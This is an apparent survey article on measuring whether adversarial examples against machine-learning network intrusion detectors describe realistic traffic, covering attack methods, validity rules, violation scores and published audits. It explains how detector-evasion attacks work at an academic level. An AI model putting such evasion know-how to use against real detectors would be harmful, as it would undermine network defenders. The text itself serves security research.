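# Measuring whether adversarial examples against network intrusion detectors are realistic

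## What makes an altered traffic record unrealistic

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it resembles an attack. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Many newer ones use a machine learning model, trained on examples of benign (harmless) and malicious traffic, to classify new traffic as one or the other. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. In intrusion detection, it is usually a record of malicious traffic altered so that the model classifies it as benign.

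Most methods for making adversarial examples come from image recognition. When researchers apply them to network traffic, they often produce records of impossible traffic, such as a conversation whose smallest packet is larger than its average packet. A detector that fails on such a record has a flaw, but perhaps not one an attacker could use. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how realistic adversarial examples are, though their definitions of "realistic" vary.

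### From packets to a classification

Suppose an attacker opens a connection to a web server using TCP, the protocol that carries much of the web's traffic. The attacker's machine sends five packets, of 40, 40, 120, 200 and 100 bytes, at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 seconds. A capture program stores the packets. A second program, the feature extractor, groups the packets that belong to one conversation and computes a row of numbers from them, called the flow record. The invented record below has eight numerical features and a protocol, and it leaves out the server's replies. Real extractors compute more features. For example, Kitsune, the detector that Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, has an extractor that produces over 100 statistics for each packet and the channel it travels on.

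The features have very different ranges, so most pipelines scale them before the model sees them. Kitsune uses the common min-max formula,

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the training data. To keep the arithmetic short, let every minimum be 0. A duration of 10 seconds, in training data whose longest flow lasts 100 seconds, becomes 0.10. Nothing guarantees that later traffic stays between 0 and 1: Kitsune learns its ranges from benign traffic, and Clements and colleagues note that many malicious inputs fall outside them.

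The protocol is a word, but most models need numbers. One-hot encoding replaces it with one column per possible value (here TCP, UDP and ICMP) and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The model takes the resulting eleven numbers and classifies the record as benign or malicious, often by comparing a score with a threshold.

| Feature | Original value | Largest value in training | Scaled | After a step of 0.05 | Back in original units |
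|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 s | 100 s | 0.10 | 0.15 | 15 s |
| Packets sent | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Bytes sent | 500 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Smallest packet | 40 bytes | 500 bytes | 0.08 | 0.13 | 65 bytes |
| Mean packet | 100 bytes | 1,000 bytes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50 bytes |
| Largest packet | 200 bytes | 1,250 bytes | 0.16 | 0.11 | 137.5 bytes |
| Bytes per second | 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 300 |
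| Longest gap between packets | 4 s | 50 s | 0.08 | 0.13 | 6.5 s |
| TCP / UDP / ICMP | TCP | – | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.05 | none |

### Editing the record and editing the traffic

The fifth column shows a feature-space change, in which the numbers in the record were edited directly, without producing any packets. Each number has moved by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, in the direction that makes the model more likely to classify the record as "benign" (the directions here are invented). The last column converts the results back to ordinary units. The smallest packet now has 65 bytes, more than the average of 50. Ten packets averaging 50 bytes should total 500 bytes, but the record has 1,000. Sending 1,000 bytes in 15 seconds gives a rate of about 67 bytes per second, but the record has 300. The largest packet's size includes a fraction of half a byte, and the conversation is recorded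 as mostly TCP but partly UDP and ICMP.

A packet-level change alters the traffic itself. If the attacker pads the last packet from 100 to 200 bytes and the extractor recomputes the record, the bytes sent rise to 600, the mean packet size to 120 bytes and the rate to 60 bytes per second. The other features don't change. The attacker wanted to change one feature but changed three, and their values are consistent because they are all computed from the same packets. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) calls the features that change unintentionally side-effect features, and points out that they may not push the model in the direction the attacker wants. Finding packets that would produce a desired record is even harder, and for many records no such packets exist.

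An altered record can also be unrealistic because producing it requires access the attacker is unlikely to have. A feature-space attack assumes the attacker can change the detector's input after feature extraction, which elShehaby and Matrawy observe an outsider ordinarily cannot do.

Studies of either kind usually report an evasion rate, the share of malicious records that the detector classifies as benign. If 850 of 1,000 altered malicious records pass, the rate is 85%. This figure means little without the rate for the same records before alteration, since a poor detector misses some anyway. The rate also doesn't measure whether anyone could have sent the traffic. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful feature-space attack shows that someone with access to the classifier's input can evade it, but does not by itself establish a weakness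 in the whole system.

### The generic attack methods

Ten methods recur in this literature, and they distribute their changes over the features differently. The step of 0.05 in the table imitates the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the same amount. The gradient is the slope of the model's error with respect to each input, and the attacker uses its sign to choose which way to move each feature. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in many smaller steps, with a limit on how far any feature can move in total. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually does the same from a random starting point close to the original. DeepFool moves the record toward the nearest point where the model's answer flips, changing each feature roughly in proportion to its influence there. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest overall change, typically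 measured by straight-line distance, and tends to make many small, uneven edits.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the most influential features, often by a lot. The elastic net method also changes few features. It extends the Carlini-Wagner search with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which drives most of them to zero.

All of these attacks need the model's gradients, but the other three, ZOO, Boundary and HopSkipJump, do not. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates gradients from the model's confidence scores, a few features at a time, and can end up altering many. The Boundary attack needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts with a record that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, so every feature may differ at first and the differences then shrink. HopSkipJump works the same way but uses the predicted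 labels to estimate a better direction, again across all features.

Attack methods such as FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA contain no knowledge of networks. Alatwi and Morisset (2021) reviewed 61 studies in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* and found FGSM among the most used methods. In encoded records, they report, FGSM adds 0.1 to a feature that can only be 0 or 1 and switches on several mutually exclusive protocol columns at once. They attribute the same faults to the other four methods. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), who reviewed 98 publications in *SoK*, judge JSMA less harshly because it changes few features and so preserves most of the relations between them. But they add that JSMA chooses the new values freely, so it produces a realistic record only occasionally and by chance.

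### The datasets

Researchers usually train a detector on a public dataset and alter records from that dataset, rather than attack a detector on live traffic. Five datasets are used repeatedly.

| Dataset | Year | Origin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 2009 | University of New Brunswick, Canada; a revision of the KDD Cup 99 data | Conventional network; denial of service, probing, break-ins |
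| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | University of New South Wales, Canberra | Conventional network; nine attack categories |
| WSN-DS | 2016 | Simulation of a wireless sensor network | Records of sensor nodes; four attacks specific to such networks |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, University of New Brunswick | Conventional network; denial of service, password guessing, web attacks, port scans, botnet |
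| BoT-IoT | 2018 | University of New South Wales, Canberra | Internet-connected devices; denial of service, scanning, data theft |

NSL-KDD was the most used dataset in Alatwi and Morisset's review, appearing in 27% of the studies, and they considered it outdated even then. Some of the genuine records in these datasets also contain errors.

### Why "small" does not mean "unnoticed"

In image recognition, an attacker wants a picture that a person sees as a stop sign and a model classifies as something else. If every pixel changes only slightly, the person notices nothing, and the picture still shows a stop sign. The distance between the original and altered pictures is therefore an imperfect measure of what a viewer would notice. The usual distances are the $L_p$ norms: $L_0$ counts the features that changed, $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance and $L_\infty$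 is the largest single change. For the altered flow in the table, $L_0$ is 11, $L_1$ is 0.55, $L_2$ is about 0.17 and $L_\infty$ is 0.05.

Nobody looks at a flow record in that way. Clements and colleagues concede that the image definition fails here, since people do not generally inspect traffic bit by bit, and they propose distance between feature vectors as a substitute. They favour $L_0$, on the ground that altering few features is a small intervention. Their own results make this hard to accept. They ran four methods against Kitsune's model on the same 1,000 benign records. (The paper labels these runs as the kind that hides malicious traffic, although they started from benign inputs, so the figures are better evidence of how the methods spread their changes than of how well an attack can hide.) All four methods succeeded every time:

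| Method | Features changed ($L_0$) | Largest single change ($L_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 1.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 3.49 |
| JSMA | 2.33 | 4.87 |
| Elastic net | 1.21 | 4.49 |

The elastic net method changed the fewest features. But the features are scaled so that the training data runs from 0 to 1, and a change of 4.49 is more than four times that range. In the example flow, adding that much to the duration would lengthen it from 10 seconds to 459, though no flow in training lasted longer than 100. Clements and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that the size of a change to the features does not correspond directly to the size of the change on the network.

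A tiny change can also make a flow record unrealistic, although a tiny edit to an image nearly always preserves its meaning. Suppose a server accepts web traffic on port 80. Because there are 65,536 port numbers, moving the attacker's flow to port 81 changes the scaled feature by only about 0.000015, which is negligible under every norm. But the attack is now aimed at a port that is probably closed.

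The features of a flow also constrain each other, as the broken sums in the table show, whereas an image attack can set each pixel to any value from 0 to 255 regardless of its neighbours. elShehaby and Matrawy list further obstacles. A flag that is already 1 cannot go higher, and some protocol numbers are unassigned. Features that describe the server's replies depend on the server, so the attacker cannot set them at will. To lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, the attacker has to send more packets.

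### Three questions about one record

Vitorino and colleagues use the Slowloris attack to show that a realistic record must describe traffic that is possible and that still carries out the attack. Slowloris opens many connections to a web server and keeps them open as long as possible, so that legitimate visitors find none free. In the example, the attacker's packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that has received nothing for 30 seconds. Three alterations to these gaps might each fool a model. With gaps of 22 to 28 seconds, the attack still works. With gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, the traffic is possible, but the attack fails because the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives. The third alteration sets the shortest gap to 26 seconds and the longest to 24, which is impossible.

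They derive two requirements from this. Validity means that a record obeys the constraints of the domain, and coherence means that it obeys those of its class, so that a Slowloris flow, for example, keeps the features that make it Slowloris. The split is useful, but coherence combines resembling a known kind of traffic with achieving what the attacker wants, and in practice a record can do one without the other. It is clearer to ask three questions.

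An altered record is unrealistic if it could not exist, like the flow in the table. Researchers can find many such records by writing down rules that every genuine record should meet (minimum not above mean, exactly one protocol) and counting the records that break them. Measures of this kind differ mainly in which rules they include.

An altered record can be arithmetically consistent and still not resemble real traffic. Suppose a record describes a TCP connection with five packets of 400 bytes each, sent over 10 seconds. The total is correctly listed as 2,000 bytes and the rate as 200 bytes per second. But the packet that opens a TCP connection ordinarily carries no data, so a 400-byte opening packet would be rare, and no simple arithmetic rule catches this. Measures of resemblance calculate the distance between a set of adversarial examples and a reference sample of genuine traffic, so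 the result depends on whose traffic is in the sample.

**Can it be sent as packets that still carry out the attack?** The Slowloris flow with the 32-second gap can be sent, but it achieves nothing. Padding can have the same effect. Extra bytes in a packet that carries a malicious database command may spoil the command, and if a packet's header no longer matches its contents, the receiving machine discards it. The record alone isn't enough to answer this question, so measures of this kind need actual packets, and preferably a target to try them on.

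A method can meet one of these criteria without guaranteeing the others. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, a 2026 comparison of detectors, moves each attack record part of the way along a straight line towards the average benign record. This necessarily brings the record closer to benign traffic. It also keeps the minimum, mean and maximum in order, provided they are in order in both the attack record and the average benign record. But it can break the rule that total bytes equal the number of packets times their average size. Moving the example flow (5 packets averaging 100 bytes, 500 in total) halfway towards a benign flow (15 packets averaging 300 bytes, 4,500 in total) gives a record with 10 packets averaging 200 bytes and a total of 2,500 bytes, when the total should be 2,000. The study restricts which features may change, and it states that its constraints do not guarantee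 a flow that an attacker could produce.

### No agreed standard

In 2021 Alatwi and Morisset found no formal criteria for deciding whether an adversarial flow is valid. They listed seven conditions that any such criteria would have to include:

- change only the features that can be changed;
- keep binary features at 0 or 1;
- keep decimal features within their allowed range;
- activate one category at a time;
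- maintain the dependencies between features;
- preserve the function of the original attack;
- retain the basic information in the flow, which restricts the direction of any change.

A program could check several items on the list from the record alone, but not whether the altered attack still works, and the list includes no test for that. The same two researchers later proposed a numerical index of what they called "attack unrealism".

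None of the later reviews reports a consensus. In *Understanding the Adversary*, Espindola, Santin, Casimiro and colleagues (2026) coded 94 studies from 2022 to 2025 and describe a literature fragmented across models, datasets and evaluation practices, with a persistent bias towards feature-space changes. In the March 2026 version of their review, elShehaby and Matrawy write that packet-level attacks still lack evaluation of whether the altered traffic remains malicious, though they base this on an earlier survey. Mukhef, Ali and Ibrahim (2025) list the lack of a standardised test that accounts for the constraints among the gaps their work addresses.

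Without a standard, some researchers limit what they claim. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) alter scaled features without checking whether a protocol would permit the result. They present their findings as a weakness of the model, not as proof that the traffic could be sent, which is fair. But an evasion rate from their study measures something different from one in a study that sent real packets.

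## Counting broken rules

The most direct test of realism is to write down rules that every genuine flow record should meet, then check an altered record against them. A record that breaks at least one rule is a void example. The altered flow in the first table above is void because its smallest packet is 65 bytes but its average packet size is only 50 bytes.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) assumes that any record computed from a real object satisfies all the rules. If that is true, one broken rule proves that a record did not come from real traffic, however ordinary it otherwise looks. Measures of resemblance cannot prove this, because genuine traffic is sometimes very unusual.

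Rules also have practical advantages. A researcher can check each record separately and see from the broken rule what to repair, such as a minimum packet size that is 15 bytes above the mean. Rules don't require a model of normal traffic, so two laboratories with the same list of rules will reach the same verdict on the same record, even if they monitor very different networks.

Although a broken rule proves that a record is unrealistic, a record that passes may still have faults that aren't on the list. For example, the TCP connection described earlier, whose opening packet carried 400 bytes, breaks no arithmetic rule but is still implausible.

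### The kinds of rule

*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) sorts the faults in adversarial flow records under four criteria, which Merzouk and three colleagues first published in 2022. A value can lie outside its range, a yes-or-no feature can hold something other than 0 or 1, a record can belong to several categories at once, and values can contradict each other. Merzouk calls these contradictions semantic faults, and they are the hardest to check for because someone has to work out how the features depend on each other. The table divides semantic faults into arithmetic relations and protocol implications, and adds two kinds of rule that other researchers use.

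| Kind of rule | Example | A record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Value range | A packet's time-to-live counter is between 0 and 255 | Time-to-live of 474 |
| Binary value | A yes-or-no feature is 0 or 1 | 0.1 |
| Single category | A flow has exactly one protocol | TCP and UDP both set to 1 |
| Arithmetic relation | Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum; total bytes = packets × mean size | Minimum 65 bytes, mean 50 |
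| Protocol implication | A UDP flow has no TCP flags | UDP with a TCP flag set |
| Class-specific | Gaps in a Slowloris flow are shorter than the server's timeout | A 32-second gap, with a 30-second timeout |
| Limit on the change | The attacker cannot reduce the number of connections | 8 connections, originally 12 |

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) separates rules about a single feature from rules that connect several. It also separates domain constraints, which all traffic must obey, from class-specific constraints, which apply to one type of attack. Domain constraints correspond to validity in the previous section, and class-specific constraints correspond to coherence. *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) requires a realistic record to meet both.

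Slowloris shows why the class-specific rules matter. In an example from Vitorino and colleagues' later review, a Slowloris flow has to use TCP, the push flag and port 80, and keep its gaps short. Moving it to another port may still give a valid flow, but it no longer ties up the web server.

Writing such rules by hand for every attack would take a long time, so the 2022 method, A2PM, derives them from data. For each class of traffic, it records the smallest and largest value of each numerical feature and which categorical values occur together. Altered numbers must stay within the recorded interval, and altered categories must match a recorded combination. In one illustration, the method replaces category B with C. Two other features had values that suited only B, so the method looks up a combination recorded with C before it alters any numbers. The method's weakness is that a combination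 missing from the data may still be possible.

Unlike the other rules, a limit on the change can only be checked against the original record, so Simonetto and colleagues allow their rules to refer to original values. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that divides features into four groups: those an attacker cannot change, those an attacker can change freely, those that depend on other features, and those that are extremely difficult to change. An attacker who edits a record has to recalculate the dependent features.

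Generators of synthetic traffic can also produce impossible flows. Ring, Schlör, Landes and Hotho give seven plausibility checks for such flows in *Flow-based Network Traffic Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). One requires that a UDP flow have no TCP flags, another that a broadcast address appear only as the destination, and a third that the total bytes be between 42 and 65,535 times the number of packets. The altered flow above passes this size check, with 1,000 bytes in 10 packets, although its total is twice what its mean packet size implies. Loose rules like this one produce few false alarms but miss faults that an exact equation would catch. A fourth check requires at least one address to be internal to the network, which was true of the network that supplied the training data but need not be true elsewhere.

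### Five ways to score a violation

For each rule $j$, let $g_j(x)$ be a number that is zero or negative when record $x$ obeys the rule and positive when it doesn't. For the rule that the minimum cannot exceed the mean, $g_j(x)$ is the minimum minus the mean. Given $N$ adversarial examples, the violation rate of rule $j$ is the share that break it:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_j(x_i) > 0]$$

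where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The share of void examples counts each record once, however many rules it breaks:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_j(x_i) > 0 \text{ for at least one } j]$$

The other three measures apply to a single record. They are the number of rules broken, $c(x)$, the total size of the violations, $p(x)$, and the distance to the nearest record that obeys every rule, $d(x)$:

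$$c(x) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[g_j(x) > 0], \qquad p(x) = \sum_j \max(0, g_j(x)), \qquad d(x) = \min_{z \in R} \lVert x - z \rVert$$

where $R$ is the set of rule-abiding records. Two facts help when a study reports only some of these figures. The average number of rules broken per record equals the sum of the violation rates. And $V$ can be no lower than the highest violation rate and no higher than their sum.

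The expression $\max(0, g_j(x))$ charges nothing for obeying a rule and charges the size of the excess for breaking it. Simonetto and colleagues extend this penalty to other kinds of condition:

| Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0, a - b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0, a - b + \tau)$, where $\tau$ is tiny |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of several permitted values | Distance from $a$ to the nearest permitted value |
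| Conditions A and B both hold | Penalty for A plus penalty for B |
| Condition A or condition B holds | The smaller of the two penalties |

Protocol implications fit this scheme when rewritten as either-or conditions. For example, "a UDP flow has no TCP flags" means that either the UDP column is 0 or the number of TCP flags is 0. The penalty is the smaller of the two values, so a record with 1 in the UDP column and two TCP flags set has a penalty of 1.

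The table below shows eight rules applied to the altered flow from the previous section. Bytes and bytes per second cannot be added, so each excess is divided by the largest training value of a feature in its rule. For the packet sizes in the fifth row, the divisor is 1,000 bytes, the largest training value of the mean packet size.

| Rule | Altered flow | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is within its training range | All are | 0 |
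| Each protocol column is 0 or 1 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The protocol columns add up to 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Packet counts and individual packet sizes are whole numbers | Largest packet 137.5 bytes | 0.0004 |
| Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum | 65, 50, 137.5 bytes | 0.015 |
| Total bytes = packets × mean size | 1,000 against 500 | 0.05 |
| Rate = total bytes ÷ duration | 300 against 66.7 | 0.047 |
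| Longest gap ≤ duration | 6.5 s and 15 s | 0 |

The flow breaks six of the eight rules. It adds one violation to the tally for each of those six and counts once as a void example. Its total penalty is about 0.31.

We can measure the distance by adding up the absolute changes to the scaled features. The smallest repair raises the mean packet size to 100 bytes, which corrects both the order of the packet sizes and the total. It also lowers the rate to 66.7 bytes per second, rounds the largest packet to 138 bytes and makes the protocol TCP. These changes add up to about 0.25. The repaired flow still has 10 packets and lasts 15 seconds, whereas the original had 5 packets and lasted 10 seconds. Someone would have to test the repaired flow to find out whether it still evades the detector.

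The number of broken rules depends on how the researcher writes them. The mixed protocol breaks two of the rules above, but someone else might write a single rule for it, or one for each column. The size of a violation depends on the scaling. Dividing the excess in packet size by 500, the largest minimum packet size in the training data, would double that penalty. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) lets researchers adjust the weight of each rule explicitly, but they still have to decide what the weights should be.

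Violations of the same size can also be different kinds of fault. In the earlier Slowloris examples, a gap of 32 seconds exceeds the server's limit by 2 seconds, and a minimum gap of 26 seconds exceeds a maximum of 24 by the same amount. The penalties are equal, even though only the first flow can exist. The distance measure avoids counting one fault twice, but it is harder to compute, particularly when the rules involve products or whole numbers. The nearest record that satisfies the rules also may not carry out the attack.

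### Merzouk's audit of seven attacks

Merzouk and three colleagues measured how often generic attacks break rules. They used NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, the last of which contains flow records from a virtual network that ran for four weeks in 2017. On each dataset they trained a small neural network with two hidden layers, then altered the malicious test records with seven attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and three versions of Carlini-Wagner, which limit the $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and $L_0$ distances respectively.

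They counted how many examples broke each of three rules: no values out of range, no non-binary values in binary features, and no more than one category at once. They reported percentages but not the number of records. Every example from FGSM, BIM and DeepFool broke all three rules on all three datasets. For the other four attacks, each cell below gives the percentage of examples that broke each rule, in the order above.

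| Attack | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIDDS-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.01 / 31.93 / 31.02 | 6.52 / 68.32 / 68.32 | 0 / 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ | 70.27 / 58.01 / 0.24 | 32.77 / 15.19 / 0.02 | 0.43 / 99.74 / 0.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ | 73.70 / 75.46 / 28.26 | 93.15 / 93.38 / 48.83 | 98.97 / 99.82 / 0.22 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | 99.38 / 100 / 0 | 99.55 / 99.97 / 0 | 99.01 / 99.92 / 0 |

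Some of the impossible values are extreme. DeepFool set the bytes received in one NSL-KDD record to minus 200 megabytes, and FGSM gave a connection in CIDDS-001 a duration of minus 22 seconds. Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ produced the time-to-live of 474 in the table of rules. That field has eight bits, so it cannot exceed 255.

The range figures need some caution because the researchers took the smallest and largest values in the original test data as the limits. A possible value outside those limits therefore counts as a violation. They also switched off clipping, which normally forces values back within limits, to compare the attacks on equal terms. Clipping would have removed many of the range violations, but not the fractional values in binary features.

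The audit doesn't report the share of examples that are void, meaning they break at least one of the three criteria, but its violation rates put bounds on that share. For Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ on UNSW-NB15, it is between 32.77% and 47.98%. On CIDDS-001, the same attack's examples rarely have values outside the permitted ranges, but at least 99.74% are void because of non-binary values. Averaging over datasets would hide the gap between these two results, and averaging over criteria would hide which rule the examples break.

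On CIDDS-001, JSMA reduced the detection rate from 99.52% to 0.47%, yet at most 1.34% of its examples break any of the three criteria. This seems to show that an attack can evade a detector almost every time without producing impossible records. But the audit's counts exclude semantic faults. Merzouk gave examples of these and left a full list to others.

The omission matters for UNSW-NB15, which stores the two parts of TCP connection setup time and their sum as three separate features. Merzouk's chart of altered features shows that JSMA changed one of the parts in about 45% of examples and almost never changed the other part or the sum. Unless the totals were already wrong, nearly half of the examples break an addition rule that the audit didn't check.

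The detection rates before and after FGSM also add up to exactly 100% on both datasets. Detection fell from 74.20% to 25.80% on NSL-KDD and from 88.01% to 11.99% on UNSW-NB15. Merzouk found no clear explanation for why FGSM, BIM and JSMA gave virtually identical results. A likely explanation is that these attacks reversed every decision, so the model caught the malicious records it had previously missed and missed those it had caught. In that case, about a quarter of the altered NSL-KDD records were not evasions, and the violation rates may include them.

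### What happens after filtering

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) removed the invalid examples to see how much of each attack's effect remained. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD and altered only malicious records, using FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA and ZOO. Their filter keeps a TCP record if its binary features are 0 or 1, no other protocol is active, and TCP permits its service and connection flag.

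In one study, up to 80.3% of the examples from an attack were invalid. After these were filtered out, severity, the study's term for an attack's effect on the classifier, fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks. The study concludes that testing with unfiltered examples can greatly overstate a detector's weakness and lead an organisation to misspend its defence budget.

The share of valid examples also depended on the model that Grini and colleagues used to generate them. The simple network produced more valid examples than the more complex ones, and with a convolutional network, PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced none. The researchers also tried examples made with the simple network on other classifiers. Removing the void examples usually reduced severity, for instance by 52.10% for PGD against a support vector machine. But it raised JSMA's severity against a nearest-neighbour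 classifier by 8.74%, because the remaining examples were more effective on average.

The paper emphasizes numerical dependencies, but its printed filter contains no arithmetic relations between features, so it would not detect a byte total that disagreed with the packet count. The filter also keeps only TCP records, so the 80.3% may include valid UDP and ICMP records if it comes from this filter alone.

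The treatment of binary features affects the result even more. Grini and colleagues write that they round these values to the nearest whole number before checking them, so 0.98 becomes 1 and passes, though it would fail an exact check like Merzouk's. But their algorithm casts the values to integers, which in most programming languages drops the fraction and would turn 0.98 into 0.

| TCP / UDP / ICMP | Exact check | After rounding | After dropping the fraction |
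|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | Void | 1 / 0 / 0, passes | 0 / 0 / 0, no protocol |
| 1.10 / 0.10 / 0.10 | Void | 1 / 0 / 0, passes | 1 / 0 / 0, passes |
| 0.90 / 0.60 / 0.00 | Void | 1 / 1 / 0, void | 0 / 0 / 0, no protocol |

This may explain a disagreement between the two studies. Merzouk found that every Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ example on NSL-KDD had a non-binary value in a binary feature, but Grini and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner produced the lowest share of invalid examples of all seven attacks. In Merzouk's audit, the $L_2$ attack changed about 14 of the 121 NSL-KDD features per record, and the largest change averaged 0.47. Rounding reverses any change of less than 0.5 to a binary feature, so it could repair many of these records. It would also reverse the changes FGSM makes to binary features with Merzouk's step of 0.1, since it returns 0.1 to 0 and 0.9 to 1.

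An exact check better reflects what a detector receives, because a one-hot encoder never outputs 0.98. Rounding is a reasonable repair, but it produces a different record, which the researcher has to run through the detector again. The printed algorithm stores the rounded record. If Grini and colleagues measured severity on those records, part of the fall they report comes from rounding away the alteration, not from discarding impossible traffic.

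### Attacks that obey the rules

Filtering a generic attack shows how many of its examples happen to obey the rules, but not how many such examples a determined attacker could find. Simonetto and colleagues tested this on CTU-13, a dataset of legitimate and botnet traffic from a university campus (a botnet is a group of hijacked computers). Their version has 756 features, of which the attacker can change 432, and 360 rules relating features to each other. They attacked a neural network using 389 botnet records.

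| Method | Obeys all rules (%) | Evades (%) | Does both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then repair with a solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD with rule penalties | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| Genetic search | 100 | 100 | 100 |

PGD's examples always evaded the detector but never obeyed all the rules. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, could repair every example, but none of the repaired examples evaded the detector. Adding the penalties to PGD's objective also failed, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to conflicts among the 360 penalties. Their genetic search repeatedly altered copies of the original record and kept those that did best on evasion, size of change and total penalty. It needed far more computation, finding rule-abiding evasions for 12.92% of records with 100 rounds and for all of them with 1,000.

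The share of void examples therefore depends on the attack method as much as on the detector. Someone who filtered the PGD results would have concluded that this network was safe, even though a different search could evade it every time without breaking a rule. Void examples can exaggerate a weakness, as Grini and colleagues argue, but filtering the results of a generic attack can just as easily understate it.

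The result also depends on the model and the rules. Against a random forest trained on the same data, the genetic search succeeded for only 5.41% of records. Simonetto and colleagues then added artificial features to the neural network's data, along with rules to keep the new features consistent. Each new feature indicated whether exactly one of two existing features was at or above its average. After they retrained the network, the success rate against it fell from 100% to 0%.

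Other researchers build the rules into the attack by projection, which moves each altered record back to the permitted region. In *CPAD*, Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) separate the features an attacker can change from those that must stay fixed. Their method repeatedly alters the most influential features and projects the result back to permitted values that satisfy the rules. They tested it on password guessing, denial of service and botnet traffic. They report that the examples evade a deep learning detector while remaining realistic and keeping the characteristics of the attack.

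A low violation rate is weak evidence for that claim if the check uses the same rules as the projection. The projection has already changed every record to satisfy those rules, so the rate should be close to zero whether or not the traffic could exist. A more informative check would use rules that the attack did not use, such as the addition rule that JSMA's examples broke on UNSW-NB15.

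## The Unrealism Index

Checking rules gives a separate violation rate for each rule, and an attack may rarely break one rule but often break another. In Merzouk's audit, one version of Carlini-Wagner almost never produced out-of-range values on CIDDS-001 but nearly always produced non-binary ones. To rank attacks by realism, a researcher has to combine such rates. *Realism versus Performance for Adversarial Examples Against DL-based NIDS* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2023) averages them into one score for "attack unrealism", the Unrealism Index.

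Alatwi and Morisset measured both evasion and realism because earlier studies had treated high evasion rates from generic attacks as proof of danger without checking whether the traffic was realistic.

### The calculation

The index has two kinds of ingredient. PF is the percentage of features that an attack alters in an average record:

$$PF = \frac{\text{average number of features altered}}{\text{total number of features}} \times 100$$

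The other ingredients are violation rates, each the percentage of attack records that break one rule. The three rules concern values out of range, non-binary values in binary features, and several categories at once, which are also the first three of Merzouk's four criteria. The index is the plain average of PF and whichever rates apply to the dataset. WSN-DS has no categorical features, and the version of BoT-IoT in the study has no binary ones, so each index has three terms:

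$$UI_{\text{WSN-DS}} = \frac{PF + V_{\text{range}} + V_{\text{binary}}}{3}, \qquad UI_{\text{BoT-IoT}} = \frac{PF + V_{\text{range}} + V_{\text{category}}}{3}$$

A score of 0 means the attack altered nothing, and 100 means it altered every feature and every record broke both rules. On WSN-DS, for example, BIM altered 92.69% of the features. All of its records had an out-of-range value and 98.79% had a non-binary value, so its index is (92.69 + 100 + 98.79) / 3 = 97.16.

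Alatwi and Morisset give two reasons for including PF. An attacker is unlikely to have fine control over every feature of the traffic, and altering most of them at once breaks the dependencies between features. The index doesn't directly check those dependencies, so PF has to serve as a proxy.

### The experiment

WSN-DS has 374,661 records of sensor nodes, and the reduced version of BoT-IoT has about 3.6 million flow records. On each dataset, Alatwi and Morisset trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers to sort records into normal traffic and four kinds of attack. They then altered the attack records with ten methods from a public software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, using its default settings. The first section covers nine of these methods. The tenth, NewtonFool, follows the gradient to reduce the model's confidence in its original answer.

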